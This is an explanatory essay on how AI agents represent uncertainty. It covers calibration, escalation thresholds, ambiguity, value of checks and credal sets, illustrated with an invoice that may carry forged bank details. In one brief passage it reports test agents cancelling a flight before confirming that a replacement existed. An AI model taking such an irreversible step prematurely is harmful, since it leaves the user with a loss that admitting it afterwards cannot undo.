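# How AI agents should represent what they do not know: probabilities, sets of probabilities and status labels

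## What an agent can do when it does not know

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, for example by looking up records, sending messages or moving money. Today it is usually a large language model connected to software tools. It often has to act without all the relevant facts. Economists and philosophers have argued for more than a century about how a decision-maker should represent what it does not know. The argument now matters to people who build agents, because how an agent records its uncertainty limits what the agent can later do about it.

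Take a purchasing agent that must pay a supplier's invoice. The invoice carries new bank details. Suppliers do change banks, but fraudsters also send forged notices of a change in the hope of collecting the payment. A payment to the right account costs 0 (beyond the sum the company owes anyway), a payment to the wrong account costs 100, and referring the invoice to a person costs 5 whichever account is right. The evidence could be in any of four states:

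- (a) A long record of similar notices shows that 96% of them are genuine.
- (b) One of two base rates applies, and the agent does not know which. It gives weight 16/19 to a rate of 0.99 and weight 3/19 to a rate of 0.80, so the mean is (16 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.80) / 19, which is again 0.96.
- (c) An upstream agent, meaning another program earlier in the same workflow, copied the details from an email, and nobody checked them.
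- (d) The supplier's own web portal still shows the old account.

States (a) and (b) give the same number. A language model will usually produce a number for states (c) and (d) if asked, although neither state gives one.

### The acts open to the agent

| Act | What the agent does | With the invoice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed | Takes the commit action, one that changes the outside world and may be hard to undo | Pays the new account |
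| Check | Looks something up without changing anything | Compares the notice with the portal, or finds the original email |
| Ask | Puts a question to someone who may hold the missing fact | Writes to the supplier's contact already on file |
| Abstain | Withholds the action and says so | Leaves the invoice unpaid and reports why |
| Defer | Lets another decider, human or machine, make this decision | Passes the invoice to a fraud-screening system |
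| Escalate | Defers to a person with authority over the agent before the action goes ahead | Sends the invoice to the finance manager, at a cost of 5 |

Abstaining, deferring and escalating differ in who decides next, though people often use the words interchangeably. In all three cases the agent leaves the money where it is, but after it abstains, there may be nobody who decides what to do next.

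Researchers who test agents draw these distinctions differently. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count a refusal, a request for clarification or any other withholding of a critical action as abstention, provided the agent is explicit about it. An agent gets no credit for silently stopping halfway or for taking the action while voicing doubts. They sort tools into lookup, verify and commit, and the order of the calls matters a good deal. Some agents in their tests cancelled a flight before finding that no suitable replacement existed, and admitting this afterwards did not restore the seat. In one test case, which closely resembles state (d), a file's metadata gives the version as 2024 while the official registry lists 2025.

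*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between asking the user, searching, taking an action the agent can undo, and taking one it cannot. For example, an agent could undo a payment that the bank can recall, but not an instant transfer.

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that the right act depends on which precondition has failed. If a required input is missing, the agent should ask for that input by name. If it cannot confirm the state of the world, it should run one limited check and then either continue or hand over. If nobody has authorized the step, it should state exactly what it is about to do and request approval. They explicitly tie the pause to the requirements of the operation rather than to the model's general level of confidence. In the invoice case, an agent could be certain that the new account is genuine and still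 have to escalate, because company policy reserves changes of payee for the finance manager and evidence about the account cannot replace that manager's permission.

### Probability, calibration and expected cost

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely a claim is. The probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1, so an agent that gives 0.96 to "the new account belongs to the supplier" also gives 0.04 to its denial.

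An agent's stated probabilities are calibrated if they match how often its claims turn out true, so that about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% are true. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write this condition as Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, where c is the stated confidence and Y equals 1 when the claim is correct. They warn that a forecaster that always states the overall average is perfectly calibrated but unhelpful. For example, an agent in state (a) that answers 0.96 for every notice will be right about the long-run frequency but will never tell a forged notice from a real one.

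Calibration also depends on the collection of claims over which it is measured. Suppose the agent is in state (b) for each of many suppliers, 16 with the high base rate for every 3 with the low one, and each supplier sends the same number of notices. The agent's probability of 0.96 is then calibrated across all the suppliers, but among those with the low rate, one notice in five is forged.

An agent can use a probability to make a decision by comparing the expected cost of each action, which is the sum of each outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. At a probability of 0.96, paying the invoice has an expected cost of 0.96 × 0 + 0.04 × 100 = 4. Referral costs 5 either way, so paying is cheaper on average. Referral becomes cheaper once the probability drops below 0.95.

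The case is deliberately close to the point where escalating becomes worthwhile, and cruder rules can give the wrong answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for people who build agents, gives a rule that an agent should escalate if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its budget. If the payment is irreversible, that rule sends the invoice to a person in all four states, whatever the evidence. In state (a), the company would pay 5 to avoid an expected loss of 4. That may be sensible if nobody trusts the estimate of 4, but the rule doesn't distinguish a well-supported estimate from a guess.

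The controller that Liu, Jiao and colleagues built for tool-using agents uses a version of the same arithmetic. It scores an act by starting with the probability that the task succeeds, then subtracting the interaction cost and the probability of a critical error, each multiplied by its own weight. A critical error is defined as an irreversible action taken without the required authorization. Ordinary logs are a poor source for these quantities because they record only the act the agent took. The team therefore saved a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, ran each permitted kind of act from the same saved state, and recorded what followed.

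### Risk, ambiguity, deep uncertainty and unawareness

The arithmetic needs a probability, which is better justified in some of the four states than in others. The classic treatment is *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), in which the economist Frank Knight set out to explain why competition does not drive profits to zero. He argued that a firm that knows the odds of each possible loss can average over many ventures and treat the losses as a fixed cost, as an insurer does, so profit has to come from situations in which nobody can work out the odds. He reserved the word "risk" for situations where the odds can be measured and "uncertainty" for those where they cannot.

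Knight based this on a division of probabilities by origin. Some follow from the structure of the situation, as with a fair die. Others, including those in state (a), come from counting similar cases, as with fire insurance. The rest are estimates made when there is no valid class of similar cases to count. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge the factory, and state (c) is closer to this type. Knight conceded that the types have no sharp boundaries, and that someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls must bet as if the chances were even. But he thought that people judge both the outcome and the quality of their own estimate of it, and that their actions depend as much on the second judgment as on the first.

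In the same year, the economist John Maynard Keynes called this quality of evidence "weight". In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) held that the probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while its weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New relevant evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Finding that 96,000 notices out of 100,000 were genuine gives the same proportion as 96 out of 100, but with more weight. Keynes's own example compares two urns. One contains equal numbers of black and white balls; in the other, the proportion is unknown and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The chance of drawing white is one half from either urn.

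Keynes admitted that he did not know what to do with the idea of weight. He held that a conclusion of high weight is not more likely to be right. He thought it plausible that weight should influence action, but he could hardly think of a clear example, and he found no evident principle for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts that he returned to the idea in his later *General Theory*, where he warns against relying on matters that are "very uncertain". In a footnote, he explains that this does not mean "very improbable" and refers back to his chapter on weight.

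Later writers call Keynes's second urn a case of ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls a prospect risky if its outcomes occur with known probabilities, and ambiguous if those probabilities are unknown or only partly known. Many people prefer known odds, as in the urn problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. State (a) is risk. State (b) is also risk if the agent fully trusts the weights 16/19 and 3/19, because it then faces a two-stage lottery with an overall chance of 0.96, but it is ambiguity if the weights are themselves guesses.

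Under deep uncertainty, the model, the probabilities or the list of possible outcomes is unknown, or the people involved cannot agree on it. Suppose fraudsters have just acquired tools that make forged notices far more convincing. The 96% record may no longer apply, and the company's security staff may not agree on the current risk. Unawareness is the special case in which a possibility is missing from the list. An agent that considers only "genuine" and "forged" has left out the genuine notice in which the supplier mistyped a digit, so it has not assigned that outcome any probability, even a low one.

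The Stanford Encyclopedia entry also distinguishes two reasons why evidence may favour neither side: there may be too little of it, or pieces of it may conflict. The first roughly corresponds to state (c), where nobody has gathered the evidence, and the second to state (d), where the agent holds two records and at least one of them is out of date or false.

### Ignorance that a fact would cure

Statisticians also distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more information would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains however much one learns. The usual way to separate the two, which Lin and colleagues set out, uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. A certain outcome has 0 bits of entropy, and a fair coin flip has 1. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the prediction obtained by averaging the candidate models' predictions. The average of the models'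 individual entropies measures the aleatoric part. The remainder, called the mutual information, measures the epistemic part and grows as the models disagree more.

In state (b), the entropy at 0.96 is about 0.242 bits, and the weighted average of the entropies at 0.99 and 0.80 is about 0.182 bits. The agent would expect to remove the remaining 0.060 bits, a quarter of the total, by learning which base rate applies. In state (a) there is only one candidate rate, so the remainder is zero and the whole 0.242 bits counts as chance.

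Yet the new account either belongs to the supplier or does not, and one phone call would settle the matter in state (a) too. Knight had already noted that with complete knowledge of dice or burning houses there would be certainty and no probability. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that whatever a language-model agent cannot infer from the conversation so far looks irreducible if the conversation is frozen there, but becomes reducible if the agent can ask one more question. The paper cites an older argument from engineering that the two names only record which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce.

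They also doubt that existing methods can measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Suppose a learner has ruled out all but two models, one under which an event is certain and one under which it is impossible. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models left. In tests they review, estimates of the two kinds were highly correlated, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so a system that outputs both may in effect be reporting the same quantity twice.

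The distinction still applies to the invoice if we define it by what the agent can do. A doubt is curable for an agent if some check it can make or question it can ask would remove or reduce the doubt, and incurable otherwise. The 4% doubt in state (a) is curable for an agent that can contact the supplier, but incurable for one that can only read the payment log. Whether reducing the doubt is worthwhile is a separate question.

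### A test for categories

Because of these distinctions, a builder may want to store more than a number for each claim. Each extra field takes effort to fill in and can be wrong, so it needs a justification. A reasonable test is whether two claims with the same probability but different categories should sometimes lead the agent to act differently, even when the stakes are the same. A label such as "fairly sure" that only renames the range from 0.90 to 0.97 fails this test, because the number already determines everything the label could.

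States (a) and (b) pass. Both claims stand at 0.96, but only state (b) gives the agent a reason to look up a base rate first. Finding out which rate applies may change its decision, because the expected cost of paying is 1 at 0.99 and 20 at 0.80, which is four times the cost of referral. In state (a) there is no second rate to look for. The word "sometimes" is needed because, if a wrong payment cost 2 instead of 100, the agent should pay in both states without looking up the base rate.

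*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) gives a shopping example with the same structure. An agent may report low confidence because many similar products match the request, or because the user wrote "find me a shirt" without giving a size or colour. It should proceed carefully in the first case and ask in the second, but a single confidence score cannot distinguish them. Matsnev's agent therefore reports both its confidence in the action and its doubt about the request as numbers, and asks when the doubt crosses a threshold. Numbers can thus distinguish kinds of uncertainty without verbal labels. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that numbers suit automated systems better, because a program can apply a threshold to a number more easily than it can interpret a sentence.

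Suppose the agent also assigns a probability of 0.96 to the new details in states (c) and (d). Lin and colleagues observe that an agent that accepts another agent's confident claim inherits the uncertainty behind it, often without knowing where the claim came from. In state (c), the natural next step is to trace the details back to the email and verify them with the supplier. In state (d), the agent should find out which of the two records is current. The two states therefore seem to call for different actions even though the probability is the same. A sceptic could reply that this difference is explained by other probabilities, those of what each check would find, and that a complete enough set of probabilities would make the categories redundant.

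There are four competing views of what the agent should record. The first is that it should keep one calibrated probability for each claim and a table of the loss from each outcome, then choose the act with the lowest expected loss. The second, based on credal sets, is that it should keep every probability distribution consistent with the evidence and consider the whole set when choosing. The third, robust choice, is that it should test each act against many possible models of the situation and prefer one that does acceptably across them. The fourth is that it should label each claim as, say, assumed, disputed or unverified, record where the claim came from and who checked it, and use the label to guide what it does next.

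## The case for one calibrated probability and a table of costs

On the first of these views, an agent can decide whether to act, check or hand over using only its probabilities and its table of costs. A label such as "ambiguous" or "unverified" adds nothing, because any information in it that is relevant to the choice should already have changed a probability. In its strongest form, the view applies the same reasoning to the agent's doubts about its own probabilities.

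### The threshold for handing over

Let p be the probability that the agent's intended action is right, E the cost of an error and C the cost of escalating. Acting costs (1 − p) × E on average, and escalating costs C. The agent should escalate when (1 − p) × E is greater than C, which is the same as p < 1 − C/E. For the invoice, the threshold is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95, as found earlier, so the agent pays the invoice when p is 0.96.

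DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, proved that for a perfectly calibrated agent this is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost. They also proved that the cost rises with any constant bias in the agent's estimates. For example, an agent that overstates every probability by 0.02 in effect uses a threshold of 0.93. It will pay an invoice whose true probability is 0.94, at an expected cost of 6, when it could have referred it for 5. (The thresholds that language models use in practice turn out to vary widely from model to model.)

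C. K. Chow worked out this rule for pattern-recognition machines in papers of 1957 and 1970. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) treats those papers as the start of research on abstaining based on confidence. Chow's machine either names a class or declines at a fixed cost c, where a mistake costs 1. It should name the most likely class only if that class has a probability above 1 − c. Referring the invoice costs a twentieth as much as an error, so c is 0.05 and the threshold is again 0.95.

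*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine can apply Chow's rule without an exact probability. If c is 0.2, it only has to determine whether the probability is above 0.8, so it does the same thing at 0.88 as at 0.96. Precision matters near the threshold, and the invoice's probability is close to it.

Chow's rule puts a fixed price on declining, whoever takes over the case. Research on "learning to defer" also counts how good that person or machine is. Lin and colleagues write the objective as the average of

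(1 − r(x)) × ℓ(f(x), y) + r(x) × (ℓ(m(x), y) + c_ask)

where x is the case, y the truth, f(x) the machine's answer, m(x) the expert's answer, ℓ the loss from a wrong answer and c_ask the fee for asking. The rule r(x) equals 1 if the machine defers and 0 if it answers, and training picks f and r together to make the average as small as possible. The best rule defers when the machine's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the fee, which need not be where the machine is least sure. Suppose the finance manager gets 2% of these invoices wrong. Escalating then costs 5 + 2 = 7, and the threshold falls to 0.93.

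### Doubt about the probability itself

The threshold treats states (a) and (b) alike, which is correct if the agent has to pay or refer immediately. To explain why looking up the base rate is useful only in (b), a defender of the view needs a way to represent doubt about the probability itself.

Pearl (2013) argues in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, a paper from 1987, that ordinary probability can already represent uncertainty about a probability. Pearl's example is a coin minted in a crooked gambler's basement. Someone might give 80% to the coin being fair, 10% to its landing heads 60% of the time and 10% to its landing heads 40% of the time. The probability of heads is then 0.5, the same as for an ordinary coin, and anyone forced to bet on a single toss should treat the two coins alike. But the 0.5 for the gambler's coin would change if the gambler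 confessed. For Pearl, being unsure of a probability means knowing of fairly likely conditions that would change it substantially if they held. A model that lists those conditions with their probabilities needs no extra notation for doubt.

The value of information is the expected saving from a check, before subtracting the cost of the check itself. In state (b), suppose the agent can look up which base rate applies. With probability 16/19 it learns that the rate is 0.99 and pays the invoice, at an expected cost of 1. With probability 3/19 it learns that the rate is 0.80 and refers the invoice at a cost of 5, because paying it would have an expected cost of 20. The expected cost with the lookup is (16 × 1 + 3 × 5) / 19 = 31/19, or about 1.63, compared with 4 without it. The lookup is worth about 2.37 in state (b) and nothing in state (a).

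By contrast, if a phone call to the supplier settles whether the account is genuine, the agent pays in 96% of cases and refers the other 4%. The expected cost is then 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, so the call is worth 3.8 in both states. Pearl makes a similar point with a hidden bell that rings whenever an ordinary coin lands heads. Hearing the bell would settle the toss, but learning that the bell exists makes nobody less sure that the probability of heads is 0.5. So a check can be valuable even when the agent has no doubt about the probability.

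Here the agent has to store a probability for each base rate as well as the overall 0.96, so defenders of the view have to give up one number per claim and accept one probability distribution over all the relevant facts. *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) describes an automatic way to combine the two levels into one joint distribution, but warns that this may lose information.

### When a stored fact is good enough to act on

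*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to agents that carry memories from one session to the next. In its example, a user supplied a shipping address sixty days ago, nothing has contradicted it since, and the agent holds it with a confidence of 0.72. If the agent is shipping printed documents, re-checking the address costs more than a mistake would. If it is shipping something valuable, it should confirm the address first, and decline to ship if it cannot. The record is identical in both cases, so no score computed from the record alone can give the right answer in both.

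They proved a general version for a single check of known cost and reliability. As the cost of an error rises, the best first move can change from acting, to checking, to declining without a check. The invoice shows how this works. Suppose a fraud-screening service charges 1 and is right nine times in ten, whether the details are genuine or forged. A clean result lowers the agent's doubt from 4% to about 0.5%, and an alarm raises it to about 27%. If referral still costs 5, the formulas give:

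| Cost of a wrong payment | Best first move | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below about 46 | Pay without checking | The check costs more than it saves |
| About 46 to 835 | Run the check, then pay on a clean result and refer on an alarm | The result changes what the agent does, and the saving exceeds the fee |
| Above about 835 | Refer without checking | Even a clean result leaves too much risk to justify the fee |

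At the actual cost of 100, the agent should buy the check, which lowers the expected cost from 4 to about 2.06. The 0.95 threshold is right only when paying and referring are the only options. The last row of the table depends on the service making mistakes. If it made none, checking would be the best first move at any stakes, provided the check cost less than 4.8.

Wang and colleagues show that if a check is scored by how much it should reduce the risk of the planned action, the score is never positive. Under Bayes' rule, the updated probabilities average out to the original one, so the expected loss of a fixed action is the same before and after the check. If an agent in state (b) will pay regardless of what it learns, its expected cost after the lookup is (16 × 1 + 3 × 20) / 19 = 4, the same as before, plus the cost of the lookup. The gain of 2.37 came entirely from the cases in which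 the agent switched to referral.

AMV-Guard is a program that runs between an agent's planning and its execution. For each proposed commit action, it lists the facts that must hold. It uses each fact's age, its source, any conflicting records and the model's own confidence to estimate the probability that the fact is wrong. It then assigns a loss to each kind of failure, such as a message to the wrong recipient, and repeatedly runs the check with the highest value net of its cost, until no check is worth running. A defender of the view could handle states (c) and (d) in the same way, by treating an unchecked source or a conflicting record as evidence that changes the probability.

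Looking only one check ahead can fail because two checks may together change a decision that neither would change alone. On the data used to tune the system, the version that looked one check ahead let through only 17.0% of the safe actions, while the version that looked two checks ahead let through all of them.

The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which agents send messages and change device settings. The team secretly changed facts in many of the test cases, so that some of the agent's memories were out of date. They ran 640 cases three times each:

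| Policy | Harmful approvals by the gate | Mean cost of checks | Cases in which an approved action went ahead | Harm from all causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always proceed | 66.67% | 0 | 100% | 68.75% |
| Always check everything | 23.67% | 1.976 | 62.67% | 28.02% |
| Checks chosen in advance | 0% | 1.843 | 38.83% | 6.82% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.219 | 44.17% | 7.03% |

AMV-Guard spent 33.9% less on checks than the static policy, which had the same information but did not revise its choice of checks after each result. Only 44.17% of actions were approved, but two-thirds of the original proposals were harmful, and the gate let through every safe one. The remaining 7.03% of harm includes cases where the agent chose the wrong action or misread the request. The gate's own figures exclude the 40 of 640 cases that began with such an error, so its 0% result applies to out-of-date memories,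 not to agent safety in general.

Results were weaker when the team moved the decision rule to AppWorld, another simulated environment. There, 7.89% of cases still ended in a harmful approval, compared with 18.95% with no gate, and task success fell from 35.5% to 28.0%.

### Handing over in the middle of a task

A small model that can call on a larger one faces the same choice repeatedly while it works. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), the small model writes its answer in pieces and after each one updates the probability that the finished answer will be right. At the last step, it should hand over if this probability is below q − γ/L, where q is the larger model's chance of being right, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the cost of a wrong answer. With the fallible finance manager in place of the larger model, the threshold is 0.98 − 5/100 = 0.93, as before.

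Earlier in the task, handing over saves the rest of the small model's work, but waiting brings more evidence about whether it will succeed. Shaikh treats this choice as an optimal-stopping problem and solves it by working backwards from the last step. In a simulation where the final threshold was 0.75, the earlier thresholds were only 0.02 to 0.08, because one more step cost very little. This policy handed over 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right, while a rule that ignored the value of waiting handed over 68% and got 93.4% right.

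Shaikh also tested a simpler version, with one constant threshold, on 257 programming tasks using the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder models. It reached about 75% accuracy with 30.2% less computation than a method that waits for the small model to finish before deciding. The test covered only one pair of small, older models, and the constant threshold left the optimal-stopping part untested. The larger model solved 80.9% of all the tasks but only 55.7% of those the small model failed, so a single value of q overstates the benefit of handing over the tasks that the small model fails.

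This approach depends on the probability being right. Shaikh proved that, for a threshold that ignores the value of waiting, a faulty estimate adds a cost of at most L times its average error. Confident errors are the worst. When 30% of the simulated failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%.

### Calibrated steps do not make a calibrated task

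Agents usually work in many steps, and multiplying an agent's confidence at each step can give the wrong probability that the whole task succeeds, even if the confidence is calibrated at every step. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that depend on the same fair coin toss. A confidence of 1/2 at each step is calibrated, and the product is 1/4. If both steps succeed only on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If step one succeeds only on heads and step two only on tails, the task never succeeds.

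If two steps have success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their outcomes have correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). The product p₁p₂ is correct only if ρ is zero.

The counterexample depends on what counts as success at a step. If a step succeeds only when the task can still be completed afterwards, then step one also fails whenever the coin makes step two certain to fail, and the counterexample disappears. But an agent cannot observe that kind of success while it works.

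A defender can reply that nobody should multiply these numbers. Multiplying each step's probability of success *given that all the earlier steps succeeded* gives the exact answer, and an agent can also directly estimate the chance of completing the whole task. Lin and colleagues tested direct estimates by asking models for one at every step, and compared them with a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the forecast and the actual success rate. The ranking score is the chance that a forecast from a successful run is higher than one from a failed run, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

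| Task and model | Calibration error: stated | Calibration error: step count | Ranking: stated | Ranking: step count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts), Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, neither difference was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. On ALFWorld, the stated forecast was clearly worse on both measures, and Llama's was worse than guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, ranked its HotpotQA runs better than the step count did, but its calibration error was 0.248 and it was overconfident at every step. The average can also hide drift across steps. On HotpotQA, Qwen went from underconfident by 0.166 at the first step to overconfident by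 0.320 at the sixth, where a mistake is probably hardest to repair.

This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to use the number a model gives when asked. It is less of a problem for the view itself, which allows the probability to come from any source. On ALFWorld the step count is a decent probability forecast, and a builder could use that instead. But correcting the stated numbers afterwards is not enough. For Llama, such a correction cut the calibration error to less than 0.001 by giving nearly every run the same forecast, and an agent cannot use that forecast to decide which run to hand over.

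### When nobody knows the losses

Someone also has to fill in the table of costs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this must be done by hand when neither the environment nor a written policy gives the losses, and that a wrong entry silently moves the threshold between proceeding and declining. For example, in one of their tests they changed only the size of the loss and kept the actions and memories fixed. At the high loss level, AMV-Guard made no harmful approvals, while a version that ignored losses made them at a rate of 64.2%. At the medium level, both versions had a rate of 64.2%.

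The usual reply is that any escalation rule implies a ratio of costs, so it is better to state the ratio openly. A company that refers every invoice below 0.95 is acting as if an error costs twenty times as much as a referral. The company also doesn't need an exact figure. In the fraud-screening example, checking first is best for any loss between about 46 and 835, and most finance departments could probably say whether the loss from a misdirected payment falls in that range.

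A company may instead know how many cases its staff can review. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a method that limits how often the system may decline to classify a case, and so needs neither a loss table nor exact probabilities. Such a limit still implicitly assigns a loss to each review, but that loss depends on staffing rather than on the harm an error does.

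Costs can also change as a task proceeds. Lin and colleagues note that two tasks may be equally likely to fail even though one agent has only opened the wrong file and the other is about to email the wrong person. The case for intervening depends on how much stepping in now would improve the result. A defender of the single probability can accept this, since it still means comparing expected costs, but the table then needs an entry for each possible act at each stage.

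### When the data are thin

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when they aren't, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Mao reports that Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argue more generally that abstaining based on confidence is usually suboptimal unless the predictor is the best possible one. They propose training a separate rule for when to abstain.

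In the invoice case, small errors in the probability cost little. If the company has seen only 100 notices and 96 were genuine, the standard error of the rate is about 0.02, so the true rate could easily be below the 0.95 threshold. But the expected loss from being on the wrong side is 100 times the distance from the threshold. If the true rate is 0.94, the agent loses 1 on average by paying. At 0.80 it would lose 15, but a rate that low is very unlikely if the next notice resembles the first 100.

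Wang and colleagues measured how much data their gate needed. When it used the model's raw confidence, 65.83% of cases ended in a harmful approval. After they fitted a correction on 10% of the training data, the figure fell to 3.40%, and with 25% it was zero. With so little data, the gate let through only 86% of the safe actions, and it needed half the data to let through all of them. These results are encouraging, but the training cases came from the same simulator as the test cases. In a separate test on unfamiliar tools and kinds of data, and on unstructured language, the rate of harmful approvals ranged from 8.23% to 15.19%, partly because the gate cannot give a probability to a fact missing from its list.

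State (b) raises a harder version of the same problem, because someone has to supply the weights 16/19 and 3/19. Let w be the weight on the bad rate, 0.80. Paying has an expected cost of 1 + 19w, so the agent should pay if w is below 4/19 (about 0.21) and refer if it is above. The example uses 3/19 (about 0.16), and few people could defend that figure against 0.22. If the agent can look up the rate for a fee of 1, the exact weight hardly matters, because the lookup is worth its fee for any w between 1/15 and 3/4. If it can't, the choice between paying and referring depends on a guess, so some theorists would keep both rates and omit the weights.

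## The case for sets of probabilities

Applied to state (b), the second view keeps both base rates and omits the weights. The usual argument for this view begins with an urn, because many thoughtful people bet on draws from it in a way that is inconsistent with any single probability.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked people to imagine an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. There are four bets:

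| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People choose between I and II, then between III and IV, and very often pick I and IV. Suppose someone who answers this way has a single probability b for black and wants the better chance of winning. Picking I over II means b is below 1/3. Bet III wins with probability 1 − b, so picking IV over III means 1 − b is below 2/3, which puts b above 1/3. No value of b fits both choices. Changing the size of the prize doesn't remove the conflict, because all four bets offer the same one.

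The pattern violates the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived the rule of maximizing expected utility with a single probability. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same amount in some event, that amount should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow. Raising both of those payments to $100 turns I into III and II into IV, so anyone who picks I should also pick III.

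Ellsberg was interested in people who kept their answers after seeing that they conflicted with the axioms. The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson followed the axioms. Howard Raiffa tended to break them and felt guilty about it. Others, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him, were content to break them.

Raiffa used a coin toss to argue against this pattern of preferences. Under plan A, you get bet I on heads and bet IV on tails. Under plan B, you get bet II on heads and bet III on tails. Someone who prefers I to II and IV to III should apparently prefer plan A. But whatever colour is drawn from the urn, each plan wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both give an even chance of $100. Ellsberg replied that adding the coin changes the problem. That reply may not be enough, but some of the decision rules below avoid Raiffa's objection in another way.

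How people bet is weak evidence about how an agent should be built. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found that people's dislike of unknown odds seemed to disappear when they judged a bet with unknown odds without comparing it to one with known odds. Another explanation for the dislike, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, is that people suspect the person offering the bet of having rigged it. That suspicion is reasonable for an invoice that may be forged, and a single probability can take it into account.

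### When the evidence does not warrant one number

The stronger argument is that the evidence may not support any single probability. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1985) distinguished imprecision from indeterminacy. An agent's probability is imprecise if it has one definite value that nobody can measure exactly. It is indeterminate if the evidence permits several probabilities, so that there is no single value to measure. If a language model answers 0.94, 0.97 and 0.95 when asked the same question three times, the spread may only reflect imprecision. In Levi's view, an agent can understand its own beliefs perfectly well and still judge that any single number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". More computing power would not change this, because it would not add evidence.

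The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book gave the field of imprecise probability its name, argued similarly that when information is scarce, clever reasoning cannot reveal a most probable hypothesis. The philosopher James Joyce gives an example like Keynes's two urns, with one coin known to be fair and another of unknown bias. An agent that uses sets assigns heads {0.5} for the fair coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the other, so its record shows which coin it has evidence about.

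A defender of the single probability can reply, much as Pearl did about the gambler's coin, that it already captures the difference, because new evidence would move the number further in one case than in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this, but points out that this difference gives the agent no reason to treat the two cases differently when it has to choose immediately.

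Another reply is that an agent with no reason to favour any possibility should spread its belief evenly over all of them. The philosopher Jake Chandler observed that the result depends on how the agent describes the quantity. Suppose the agent knows only that between 1% and 20% of notices are forged. Spreading its belief evenly over that range gives an average rate of 10.5%, so paying the invoice has an expected cost of 10.5. But the agent could describe the same range as "one notice in N is forged", with N between 5 and 100. Spreading its belief evenly over N gives an average rate of about 3.2%, so paying has an expected cost of about 3.2. A referral costs 5, so the agent refers under the first description and pays under the second, although it has the same information in both cases.

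Conflicting evidence causes a different problem. In state (d), an agent that trusts the notice might give a probability of 0.99, and one that trusts the supplier's portal might give 0.30. Their average is 0.645, which neither record supports. Ellsberg used "ambiguity" to cover conflict as well as scarcity. In Ellsberg's account, ambiguity depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of information, and may be high even when there is plenty of it.

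A credal set is the set of probability distributions that the evidence leaves open. The lower probability of a claim is the smallest value that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. If the two base rates in state (b) are 0.80 and 0.99 and the agent has no weights for them, every mixture of the two is open. "The account is genuine" then has a lower probability of 0.80 and an upper probability of 0.99, and its denial ranges from 0.01 to 0.20. The lower probabilities of the claim and its denial add up to 0.81, which is 0.19 short of 1, and this gap is one measure of how much the evidence leaves undetermined. In state (a) the lower probabilities add up to 1. When the agent learns something, it updates each member of the set by the ordinary rules and keeps the results as its new set.

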